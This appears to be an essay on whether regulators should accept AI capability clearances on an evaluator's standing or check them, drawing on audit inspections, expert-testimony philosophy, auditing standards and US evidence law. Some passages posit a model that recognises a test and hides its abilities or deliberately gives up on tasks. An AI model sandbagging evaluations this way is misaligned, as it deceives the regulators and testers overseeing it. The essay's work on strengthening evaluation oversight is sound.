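The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they seem risky and adds some at random, so its deficiency rates probably overstate how often audits in general are deficient. Nobody can work out the overall rate from the published figures. The Center for Audit Quality points out that the rates may also be hard to compare across firms or years.

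It is also unclear how much of the recent improvement is real. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and then to 5 per cent, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the four firms' combined improvement in the last year, and puts the likelihood that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, but that doesn't mean auditing got better. Inspectors don't pick most audits at random, so a change in which audits they picked could also have lowered the rate.

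Another possible explanation is that the regulator has become gentler. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to dispute the findings, after which the board may change them. The final reports for the four firms carried the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests this may be because some firms got findings removed, but concedes that this is speculation. The PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement the year before but has not published one this time.

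The doubt about inspectors concerns their candour rather than their competence. The law keeps their drafts confidential, so an investor who sees the 8 per cent figure cannot tell how many findings were dropped before the final version. A company's audit committee is better placed because it is free to ask its auditor what the draft contained.

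## Arguments for accepting a verdict on the evaluator's standing

Nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them. He concludes that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does, and that it is sometimes irrational to insist on thinking it through for oneself.

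### Hardwig's argument

For a regulator that has received a clearance, the argument goes like this:

1. The evaluator has good reasons for the verdict.
2. The regulator doesn't have those reasons, and couldn't judge them if it did.
3. The regulator has good reasons to believe that the evaluator has good reasons.
4. So it is rational for the regulator to believe the verdict.

On most subjects, most people lack the reasons an expert has for a conclusion. A layperson usually hasn't done the research and may never be able to, can't tell whether the expert's evidence is good, and may not understand it. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever obtain the evidence for his belief that relativity is correct. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics article with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting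 the data took perhaps another 50, and many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig argues that if relying on experts were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. Someone who tried to avoid this dependence altogether would end up with crude and untested opinions.

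Hardwig grants that a layperson can have good reasons for a belief even when the expert turns out to have none, for instance because an impostor survived careful inquiries. The regulator's rationality therefore depends on step 3. Evidence of competence does not quite establish that step, because it shows that the evaluator usually has good reasons for her verdicts, not that she has them for this one. Hardwig requires the layperson to have good reason to believe that the expert "has conducted the inquiry necessary" to have evidence for the conclusion. A credential is good evidence that a tester could conduct such an inquiry, but if she mistyped the network address she did not conduct it, and her credentials would not show the mistake. In *Experts*, Grundmann defends deference to experts but similarly holds that an expert's judgement may fail to be a "manifestation of expertise" if bias or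 a vested interest has influenced it.

The audit inspections showed that fully qualified firms sometimes issue opinions without enough evidence. Hardwig's argument still has some force. If competent evaluators have good reasons for their verdicts 95 per cent of the time, a regulator that knows nothing else can be 95 per cent confident that a particular competent evaluator does, which may well be enough for belief. But the strength of the argument then depends on the percentage, and regulators of AI have little evidence from which to estimate it.

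Hardwig would say that the regulator's reasons show only that the evaluator knows what she is talking about, and are not evidence for the verdict. He thinks the case for a conclusion is no stronger after a layperson discovers that an expert has evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and treats a good reason to think that an expert has good reasons as evidence for the conclusion itself. This seems right, because a clearance from the evaluator in the earlier table divides the odds of danger by 9.5, and anything that changes the odds that much is evidence in the ordinary sense.

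Hardwig also leaves more room for checking than his conclusion suggests. He objects to laypeople making their own diagnosis, even after reading up on the subject, but not to their asking a second expert about the first, although he points out that this only refines their dependence and doesn't end it. The second expert might vouch for the evaluator's reputation or examine her files, and only examining the files would verify the verdict. Hardwig says scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. That would be a poor rule for clearances, because a broken test can produce the same report as a sound one without anything seeming fishy.

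Hardwig thinks laypeople may also refuse to defer when they have reason to think an expert is lying, biased, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias. But experts can do this only if they see the work, which California's AB 1405 does not ensure.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

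In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman thinks it need not be (*Experts*, 2001). A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Goldman suggests five possible sources of evidence for a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The table applies them to the hacking evaluation.

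| Source of evidence | What the regulator might learn | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the tester can answer a critic who calls the test too easy | The conclusion, if the regulator can follow the argument; otherwise the expert |
| Agreement of other experts | Whether a second team also failed to find the capability | The conclusion, if the second team worked independently |
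| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Whether the tester has a certificate or a good name among her peers | The expert |
| Interests and biases | Whether the tester hopes for more work from the developer | The expert, sometimes in relation to this verdict |
| Track record | How often the tester's past verdicts held up | The expert |

Most of what a regulator can easily find out is about the expert. To learn about the conclusion, it needs an argument it can follow or a second examination. A second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true.

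Evidence about evaluators' interests can be strong without identifying any wrong verdict. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader of a favourable company-sponsored report therefore has good reason to be less confident in it, even though she doesn't know whether that report would have reached a different conclusion with another sponsor.

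Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a listener's belief. He calls the justification direct when the listener has good reason to accept the premises and to think they support the conclusion. This is hard for novices because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But experts also make exoteric statements, which outsiders can judge. A regulator may not know whether a particular attack should have worked, but still understand that every test session ended after an hour and that a real attacker would have longer.

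Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform in argument. Suppose one expert answers every point her rival makes, but the rival doesn't answer her main points. The regulator can't judge the answers, but the best explanation for the difference may be that the first expert knows more about the question, in which case she is more likely to be right. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. This kind of evidence also requires a critic, and many clearances reach the regulator without one.

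Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because some claims that only experts can assess in advance, such as the date of an eclipse, later become obvious to everyone. Huang, in *Track Records*, found that even perfect records can mislead. She simulated scientists estimating the bias of a coin. Each scientist tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how well everyone's predictions had done so far. When the scientists learned only from their own tosses, those whom the others rated most highly were increasingly the most accurate. When they also moved their estimates towards those of colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate, and a high reputation became a much poorer sign of accuracy.

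Luck explains much of this. A few of the simulated scientists made good predictions early on by chance, the others copied them, and soon everyone's estimates were so similar that it was hard to tell them apart by their track records. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. A coin is far simpler than an AI model, so the simulation shows only what can happen. But the scientists went wrong in conditions much like those of AI evaluation, where track records are short and a few names get a great deal of attention.

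### Mixing in one's own judgement

Even a regulator with its own technical staff might do better to ignore their opinions and accept the evaluator's verdict. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people who accept an authority should let its judgement replace their own, and Linda Zagzebski has extended this idea from politics to belief. On their view, an expert's testimony is a preemptive reason, one that replaces the listener's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. The listener remembers her other reasons but stops counting them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't consider that he is in a hurry. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with intellectual independence, because a conscientious person who sees that an authority is more likely to be right than she is will decide for herself to believe it.

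The main argument for preemption is that it gives the layperson more correct answers. For example, suppose an expert is right 90 per cent of the time and a layperson 60 per cent, on questions with two equally common answers. They make their mistakes independently, and neither is better at recognising one answer than the other. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the remaining 42, where the expert will be right 36 times and the layperson 6 times. If the layperson always follows the expert, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own opinion in a third of the disagreements, with no way of telling which third to choose, she loses 12 correct answers and gains 2, and ends up with 80.

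*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about 75 per cent of the time, so they would be right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if their guesses were unrelated to the order of the colours.

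Lackey replies that these results justify following the expert but not ignoring all other evidence. The layperson could count her own opinion as weak evidence, find that the expert's outweighs it every time, and still get 90 answers right. She would also learn that the expert is right more often when the two agree (54 out of 58, or 93 per cent) than when they disagree (36 out of 42, or 86 per cent).

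This difference can affect what a regulator should do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as holding a model back for a reliable check. If the regulator has only the expert's clearance, the chance of error is 10 per cent, and by the rule given earlier it has no reason to prefer either course. If its own staff, who are right 60 per cent of the time, also think the model harmless, the chance falls to about 7 per cent and the regulator should allow the release. If they think it dangerous, the chance rises to about 14 per cent and the regulator should wait. The regulator would believe the expert in both cases, but if it had screened off its staff's opinion, it could not tell the cases apart.

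Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against obviously false verdicts. Her example is a churchgoer who accepts her pastor as a moral authority and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject it. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous statement can destroy the listener's belief that the speaker is an authority, as it would for a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey says that people in many groups keep trusting leaders who say such things, and that Zagzebski's view makes these people's beliefs rational. Also, a listener can find a claim outrageous only in light of what else she knows, so she has already started weighing evidence when she does.

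Lackey has the stronger argument here, but it gives regulators little protection because false clearances seldom sound outrageous. For example, "The model cannot break into a well-defended network" is equally believable whether or not the test was sound.

A regulator needs new information to catch such an error, and Raz's argument does not rule out using it. He explicitly assumed that no other relevant information was available, so he was comparing the authority's judgement with a less reliable judgement on the same question. A check can find something the evaluator never saw. Suppose an evaluator has issued 1,000 clearances, of which 100 are wrong. In 20 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, a fault kept the attacks from reaching their target. A clerk could send back every report whose logs showed the fault without having an opinion about whether any of the models could hack. That would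 leave 975 clearances, of which 80 would be wrong, and the error rate would fall from 10 to 8.2 per cent.

Grundmann defends deference by arguing that laypeople should set aside their own reasons because the expert has considered more evidence and reasons better from it. This is persuasive when the expert has already taken the layperson's reasons into account. It is much less persuasive when the layperson holds a log file that the expert never opened, even if the expert knows far more about everything else. But a check that uses new evidence must also be reliable, because a clerk who misread the logs and sent back sound reports at random would only cause delay.

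Lackey would treat experts as advisers, who should be able to explain their testimony, and would weigh that testimony as evidence. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist is relying only on the word of a competent colleague, who did not go into the test results. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis is true, but thinks she should not flatly assert it, because she could not answer questions about it. A regulator that announced that a model was safe after reading only the last line of an evaluator's report would be in the same position.

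### Trust and transparency

Some philosophers think checking is incompatible with trust. Arnon Keren, in *Trust and Belief* (2014), uses Raz's idea to explain trust. Someone who trusts another person has a reason not to take precautions against being let down, and someone who takes them anyway does not fully trust that person. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that people can trust objects this way as well as each other. A climber who trusts a rope does not keep wondering whether it will hold. People with limited time and attention could do very little if they never stopped asking such questions.

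Keren's account describes what trust is like, but it doesn't establish whether an evaluator deserves a regulator's trust. A regulator that checks a verdict may not fully trust the evaluator in Keren's sense, but it may have better grounds for relying on her afterwards. Checking and trusting can also happen at different times. A climber can inspect a rope on the ground and then stop thinking about it on the way up. Similarly, if an agency checks a random sample of every evaluator's reports, no evaluator has reason to feel singled out for suspicion, and officials can accept most reports without checking them.

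Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that experts often have reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, or act only on the reasons that outsiders can follow. An experienced tester might notice that a model gives up on certain tasks in a way that looks deliberate. If she doubted that she could defend this impression to a committee, she might leave it out and report only the benchmark scores. The regulator would then get a more transparent but less informative report. Nguyen doesn't reject transparency altogether, since he accepts that it also roots out corruption.

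Openness about methods, which NTIA suggests may be the most important check on an audit's quality, could also lead evaluators to choose worse tests. An evaluator who expects hostile questions from outsiders might choose a multiple-choice test because it is easy to explain to the public, even though it is a poor measure of whether a model can hack.

But others can check a verdict without the evaluator having to explain herself to laypeople. She can show her records to another experienced tester, who would understand why the model's failures looked deliberate. Or a second team can run its own tests without hearing her reasons. Nguyen's argument therefore counts mainly against having the public or untrained officials do the checking. It also gives a regulator some reason to keep expert reviews confidential, though that makes it harder for everyone else to know whether the reviewers did their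 job.

### Whether outsiders can apply the tests

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices cannot use Goldman's five sources as Goldman hoped. They can't distinguish a well-informed answer from a well-rehearsed one, and a practised debater will usually outshine a genuine expert who has not learned to debate. To judge whether experts agree for good reasons, novices would have to know how much reliance on colleagues is normal in that field, which is something insiders learn. If they ask other experts for an appraisal, they first have to decide which of those experts to believe. People with excellent credentials appear on both sides of long disputes. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Each side in that dispute also accuses the other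 of a financial interest.

Levy's example about track records fits clearances well. If a car's new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the driver still can't tell whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a model that causes no harm after release may have lacked the dangerous capability, or it may have had the capability but nobody tried to use it.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions in another field by assessing the evidence themselves, and they generally treat the results as unreliable. Levy thinks that novices who judge between experts are doing much the same with even less knowledge. In his view, people use credentials, reputations and interests to extend trust they already have. People who trust an institution, such as a university, will tend to trust the experts it employs, and will find them just as convincing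 if the institution is a bad one.

Levy's critique favours deference over amateur judgement. It weakens the reasons a relying party can have for trusting an evaluator, so she has less assurance that she has chosen the right expert. But Levy thinks novices have even less prospect of settling the disputed question themselves, so his argument counts still more heavily against amateur checks of a conclusion. He also agrees with Hardwig that people can gain knowledge from experts they can't assess, provided their trust is well placed.

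Levy is mainly concerned with public controversies in which one side may be deliberately imitating expertise. A regulator with a report from one evaluator is often in an easier position, because it can hire people who know the field. Its position would be harder if the developer had looked for a lenient evaluator with impressive credentials.

Grundmann shares much of Levy's scepticism. He gives little weight to skill in debate and thinks track records are useful only in some fields. He would have laypeople rely first on membership of the scientific community, provided science is working properly, and then on agreement among its members. That agreement is evidence about the conclusion itself, and it is strongest when the experts have judged independently. A single evaluator's clearance lacks such agreement, so a regulator that followed Grundmann's advice would often have to seek another expert's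 judgement.

Levy's own remedy is to change the institutions around the layperson. When towns and cities grew too large for buyers to know every seller personally, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways of showing who was reliable. He wants an equivalent for expertise, so that visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely. A credential could become such a sign for AI evaluators, but its issuer would have to find out how often its holders' verdicts were right, which would require experts to check some of them.

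## Arguments for requiring a check, and what courts and auditing standards demand

Deference to experts is easiest to defend as a way of forming beliefs. The argument for checking is mainly about what a relying party may do with a belief once it has one:

1. A relying party should accept a verdict only if it has evidence that bears on that verdict.
2. An evaluator's standing is the same whether or not something went wrong this time, so it cannot reveal a failure in a particular case.
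3. When a wrong verdict would be costly and a check is affordable, acting without looking for such a failure is unjustified.
4. So in those circumstances a relying party should not act on standing alone.

The demand for evidence about the verdict adds little to the argument for requiring a check, because an evaluator's standing is already evidence about every verdict she gives. A critic could insist on evidence that has nothing to do with who gave the verdict, but that would assume what the argument sets out to prove. The argument depends much more on the claim that standing cannot show which verdicts are wrong. If an evaluator is right 95 per cent of the time, a regulator that knows only this must treat her next hundred reports alike. To learn which ones to send back, it would need something like her logs.

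### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied heavily on the standing of credit rating agencies, whose ratings are verdicts on how likely a borrower is to repay. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to grade them, with AAA as the safest grade. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that the government certified the agencies, and that a bank that failed to get an AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. Most investors trusted the rating without examining the loans, and the ratings turned out not to match the risks.

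This kind of shopping around can make the ratings that investors see less reliable without changing any agency's error rate. Suppose each of three agencies wrongly gives AAA to 10 per cent of the packages that don't deserve it, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that keeps asking until one of them gives AAA will get that rating for 27 per cent of its undeserving packages (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). An investor who knew each agency's error rate exactly would still underestimate the risk of a wrong AAA by a factor of nearly three. To do better, she would have to find out whether another agency had refused the package, or look at some of the loans.

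The ratings only partly support the premise about undetected failures. Anyone could learn that the banks paid for the ratings, which was a reason to doubt all of them, although it did not show which packages were bad. Scholl also mentions a proposal to assign agencies at random, which would have stopped banks from shopping for ratings without requiring anyone to check them. Some checks would also have failed, because the agencies' models generally treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely, and an investor who repeated the calculation with the same assumption would have arrived at AAA again.

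Scholl uses the history to argue against letting AI developers choose among licensed verification organisations. His opinion piece makes a good case that the rating agencies had a reason to be lenient, but it gives no figures on ratings, so it can't show how many bad ratings came from leniency and how many from bad models.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a check is "affordable" depends on what it would save. The rule given earlier assumed a check that reliably catches the error. Few checks do, so a more general version counts only the errors that the check would remove. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the check lowers the probability of acting on a wrong verdict, *L* the loss from acting on one, and *K* the cost of the check, including any delay. The relying party should check when

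Δ*p* × *L* > *K*.

The clearance in the middle row of the earlier table has a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose that a second team would catch 60 per cent of the dangerous models that the first team missed, that releasing a dangerous model would cost $50 million, and that hiring the second team and waiting for its results would cost $1 million. Then Δ*p* is 0.60 × 0.095 = 0.057, and the check saves $2.85 million on average, so the regulator should pay for it. For a clearance in the top row, which has a 0.55 per cent chance of being wrong, the same check would save only about $165,000, so the regulator should not pay for it.

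The second team may also raise false alarms. If it reports danger in 5 per cent of harmless models, and each false alarm causes a delay costing $4 million, the average cost of the check rises by about $181,000 (0.905 × 0.05 × $4 million). That doesn't change the decision here, but a much higher rate of false alarms would. Even without false alarms, the check is worth $1 million only if the second team finds at least 21 per cent of the first team's misses, and a team that reused the first team's benchmark might find fewer.

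The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that buys a hacking-capable model may suffer little of the harm if a customer misuses it, so a check may seem a waste of money to the company even if it is worth its cost to society. Scholl points out that people who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient auditor because they won't bear all the risks. A regulator should include everyone's losses in *L*, which is one reason it may have to demand a check that neither the developer nor its customers would pay for.

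### Who checks the checker

Any team can be wrong, including one hired to check another, but under the cost rule the regulator should stop hiring once the next team would cost more than it would save on average. If the second team also clears the model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 9.5 to about 4.2 per cent. A third team with the same abilities, whose mistakes were independent of the others', would save about $1.27 million on average and cost about $1.19 million, including false alarms, so it is just worth hiring. If it also clears the model, the chance falls to about 1.8 per cent, and a fourth team would save about $550,000 on average but cost more than twice as much.

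The series of checks ends because each one leaves less for the next to find. Real teams share methods and blind spots, so further checks of the same kind would usually stop being worthwhile sooner than in this example, even though more of the danger would remain. A different kind of check may then be more worthwhile than another team.

Relying on an evaluator's credentials doesn't avoid the regress either. A credential is only as reliable as the body that issued it, and somebody has to judge that body, and then whoever judged it. If a check were worthless until someone had checked the checker, a credential would be worthless for the same reason. But some checks do avoid the regress, because they end in something that a person with no expertise can confirm.

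### Auditors who rely on other experts

Auditors often rely on experts for estimates they can't make themselves, such as a geologist's estimate of how much oil lies under a field or an actuary's estimate of how long a company's pensioners will live. Two sets of rules govern what an auditor must do before using such an estimate. ISA 620 is the international standard, and the board that writes it, the IAASB (2026), published amendments to it in January. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* applies to audits of US public companies when the auditor hires an outside specialist. Both have separate requirements for the expert and for the expert's work.

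| What the auditor examines | ISA 620 | AS 1210 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's ability | Competence, and the capability to use it in this engagement | Knowledge, skill and ability, including certification, experience and reputation |
| The expert's objectivity | Interests and relationships that may threaten it | Relationships with the company and other conflicts of interest |
| The findings | Whether they are relevant, reasonable and consistent with other audit evidence | Whether they are consistent with the specialist's own results, other evidence and the auditor's understanding of the company |
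| Assumptions and methods | Whether significant ones are relevant and reasonable in the circumstances | More work ordinarily needed if methods were inappropriate or significant assumptions lacked a reasonable basis |
| Data | Whether significant source data are relevant, complete and accurate | More work ordinarily needed if the specialist lacked a reasonable basis for the data |

Both standards require an expert to have good standing, but neither treats it as sufficient. An auditor who finds that an expert lacks the required ability must not use the expert's work. The new text of ISA 620, which takes effect for audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, states this explicitly and extends it to threats to objectivity that the auditor can't reduce to an acceptable level. An auditor who is satisfied with the expert must still evaluate the work. If the expert belongs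 to the auditor's own firm, the firm's training and quality controls may justify a lighter review, but the auditor remains responsible for meeting every requirement.

AS 1210's test for how much review is enough is close to the cost rule. The extent of the review depends on the significance of the specialist's work to the auditor's conclusion, the risk of a material misstatement, and the specialist's ability. The auditor can therefore do less review when the specialist is more able, but must still do some. If the specialist has a relationship with the company that affects her objectivity, the auditor must do more work on her data, assumptions and methods, or hire another specialist.

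An auditor can usefully review a geologist's valuation of an oil field without redoing the geology. She can check whether the geologist studied the field that the company owns, whether the production figures match the company's records, and whether the report assumes the same oil price as the rest of the accounts. An outsider can judge all of these, and mistakes in them can ruin an otherwise expert valuation. But she would probably miss a purely geological error that fitted everything else she knew.

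A regulator could apply the same questions to the hacking evaluation. ISA 620's notes explain capability partly in terms of time and resources, so the regulator would ask about the two-week deadline and the one-hour sessions. Asking about methods would draw attention to the multiple-choice test. Asking about data would lead someone to check the logs, and they might find the mistyped address if the logs recorded which machine the model had attacked. These questions would not expose a model that had recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

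### Expert witnesses in US courts

American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children had serious birth defects, and their parents blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts also had impressive credentials, so credentials could not settle the matter. These experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure, and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier human data.

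The lower courts had excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their techniques, a test from a 1923 case about a primitive lie detector. The Supreme Court replaced it with a more flexible inquiry. A trial judge must ensure that scientific testimony is reliable and relevant, and may ask whether anyone has tested the technique, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The method must also fit the question. Astronomers can establish that the moon was full on a certain night, but that doesn't help show that somebody behaved irrationally without evidence linking the two. But the judge had to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate".

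That restriction was hard to maintain. An expert can use a sound method and still claim more than the results support. For example, an evaluator might run a good one-hour test and report that the model could not hack. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer after working with fluid that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. His experts said that the PCBs had probably contributed. They cited experiments in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs and the mice developed a different kind of cancer. They also cited four studies of people. In the first, the researchers declined to link lung cancer deaths to exposure at a plant. The second found an increase in lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant. The third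 did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the testimony. The Supreme Court held that she could do so, but did not say that she had to. It said that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that no rule requires a court to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word (*ipse dixit*). A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

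Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. Joiner's experts had weighed all the evidence together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and had never claimed that any single study proved their case. The trial judge had nonetheless dismissed the studies one by one. Weak studies can add up to stronger evidence. If four independent studies each doubled the odds that PCBs promote lung cancer, together they would multiply the odds by 16. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably have drawn an inference from the two studies of workers at plants that made or used PCBs, together with other research. His objection doesn't justify relying on the study that never mentioned PCBs, but it does show that a person who checks a conclusion without understanding how the expert combined the evidence may reject a good one.

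Two justices addressed whether judges are competent to do this. In *Daubert*, Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted that the rules required or allowed judges to become "amateur scientists". In *Joiner*, Justice Breyer conceded that judges lack scientific training but said this did not excuse them from the duty. He noted that they can question the experts before trial, hire specially trained clerks, or appoint an expert of their own. Breyer's answer is more useful for regulators, because a relying party that cannot judge a verdict can often arrange for someone else to do so. It does not help a member of the public who reads that a model is safe but has no power to make such arrangements.

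The law review article *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner* argues that the Court gave little reason for these changes, and that *Joiner* rests on the same kind of bare assertion that it lets judges reject from experts.

Congress and the courts have since written much of this into the rules. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires an expert witness to be qualified. It also requires the side that calls the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. Until December 2023, the last requirement was that the expert had applied the methods reliably. The new wording focuses on the opinion itself. The committee that drafted it said that it "more clearly empowers the court to pass judgment on the conclusions",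 according to Arnold & Porter's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023).

Overconfident forensic experts were a major reason for the 2023 amendment. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the committee's reporter, recounts that he proposed a ban on overstating conclusions after finding that forensic experts had done so in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The Department of Justice opposed the ban, and other members feared endless arguments about words such as "definitely". The committee settled for the smaller change and a note that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their methods are subjective. The amendment also responded to courts that had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly.

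Even now the judge does not decide whether the expert is right. The committee's notes from 2000, which the U.S. Code prints with the rule, say that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge may admit two experts who contradict each other. But if an expert reaches a conclusion that others in the field would not, the judge may suspect that she misapplied the method. An unusual conclusion is a sensible reason to recheck the work.

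Examining every expert like this would leave little point in having experts, and the 2000 notes do not require it. Under those notes, the rule does not justify automatically challenging every expert, exclusion is the exception, and a judge may skip the inquiry when she can properly take the reliability of an expert's methods for granted. Under the 2023 note, a judge need not make a finding of reliability unless somebody objects.

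That arrangement saves a lot of effort, but it depends on an opponent with a reason to look for flaws. A clearance often has no such opponent, because the developer is happy with it, the evaluator stands by it, and the people whom a mistake would harm may never see the report. A regulator therefore has to choose which verdicts to examine, either by their stakes or at random, whereas a judge can wait for objections.

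The same committee has also considered a rule for machine-generated evidence offered without a human expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. A machine has no credentials and can't be cross-examined, so judging its reliability depends almost entirely on examining how it produced the result. The proposal met strong objections, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the standing committee sent it back for further study in June 2026.

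### Company directors

Company law can be far more permissive. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's opinion, provided that they reasonably believe the matter lies within the expert's competence and that the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. The section doesn't require directors to examine the expert's data or methods, which an auditor would have to do. But in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's supreme court said that reliance would not protect directors who overlooked an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised.

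An Australian court applied a stricter standard in 2011. Centro, which owned shopping centres, had published accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of its debt as long-term when it was due within a year. A related company's accounts contained a similar error of about A$500 million. The accounts also failed to disclose guarantees worth US$1.75 billion. Management had prepared the accounts, and a major audit firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found nothing wrong. The directors argued that they had been entitled to rely on both.

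Justice Middleton of the Federal Court disagreed. He accepted that directors must delegate and take advice, but held that they must also give their own attention to accounts that the law requires them to approve. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and needed only basic financial literacy to notice that the accounts did not match. Australia's Corporations Act likewise presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable only if she independently assessed the advice in light of what she knew about the company.

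The two countries differ in how much they expect of directors, but much of the contrast between section 141(e) and the other rules comes from their different purposes. Section 141(e) governs whether directors must pay personally when advice turns out to be wrong. If they had to, few sensible people would sit on boards, and those who did might refuse every risky investment. A legislature can therefore reasonably excuse a director for trusting a carefully chosen expert without claiming that the expert's conclusion needed no check. ISA 620, AS 1210 and Rule 702 govern whether a conclusion is good enough to pass on to others, such as investors or a jury, who will depend on it and have less chance to examine it.

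The difficulty of checking explains much of the remaining difference between the two cases. Directors in Delaware may need an expert on a subject they know nothing about, and a proper check could mean hiring another. Centro's directors had the accounts and access to the relevant facts. Checking would have taken little effort compared with the harm it might have prevented, since a wrong figure could mislead thousands of investors.

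A regulator that approves a model because an evaluator has cleared it passes that conclusion on to the public, so its position is closer to the auditor's than to the Delaware director's. If its officials chose the evaluator carefully and the clearance proves wrong, they may deserve the director's protection from personal liability, but that would not justify releasing the next model without looking at the logs.

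## Checking a verdict by repeating the work

Logs show only what somebody recorded. A regulator that wants its own evidence can have another team repeat some or all of the work, which auditors call re-performance.

In a full re-performance, the other team repeats the whole test using the original procedure and compares the results. If the evaluator mistyped a network address, the other team would probably type it correctly, and its attacks would reach the target. Re-performance can also expose an evaluator who left three successful attacks out of the report. If the model succeeds in 1.5 per cent of attempts, another two hundred attempts will include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, a team that follows the same procedure repeats its flaws. It would also stop every session after an hour or ask the same multiple-choice questions, and a model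 that recognised the test the first time would probably recognise it again.

An expert who gives a second opinion answers the same question using the method she thinks best. She might let the model work for six hours on a realistic network and discover that the original procedure was too easy on it. But if the two results differ, the regulator has to work out which method was at fault. An expert who reads only the evaluator's report and logs can criticise the method but won't find the three missing runs. She may also share the evaluator's mistaken assumptions if they trained in the same places and read the same papers.

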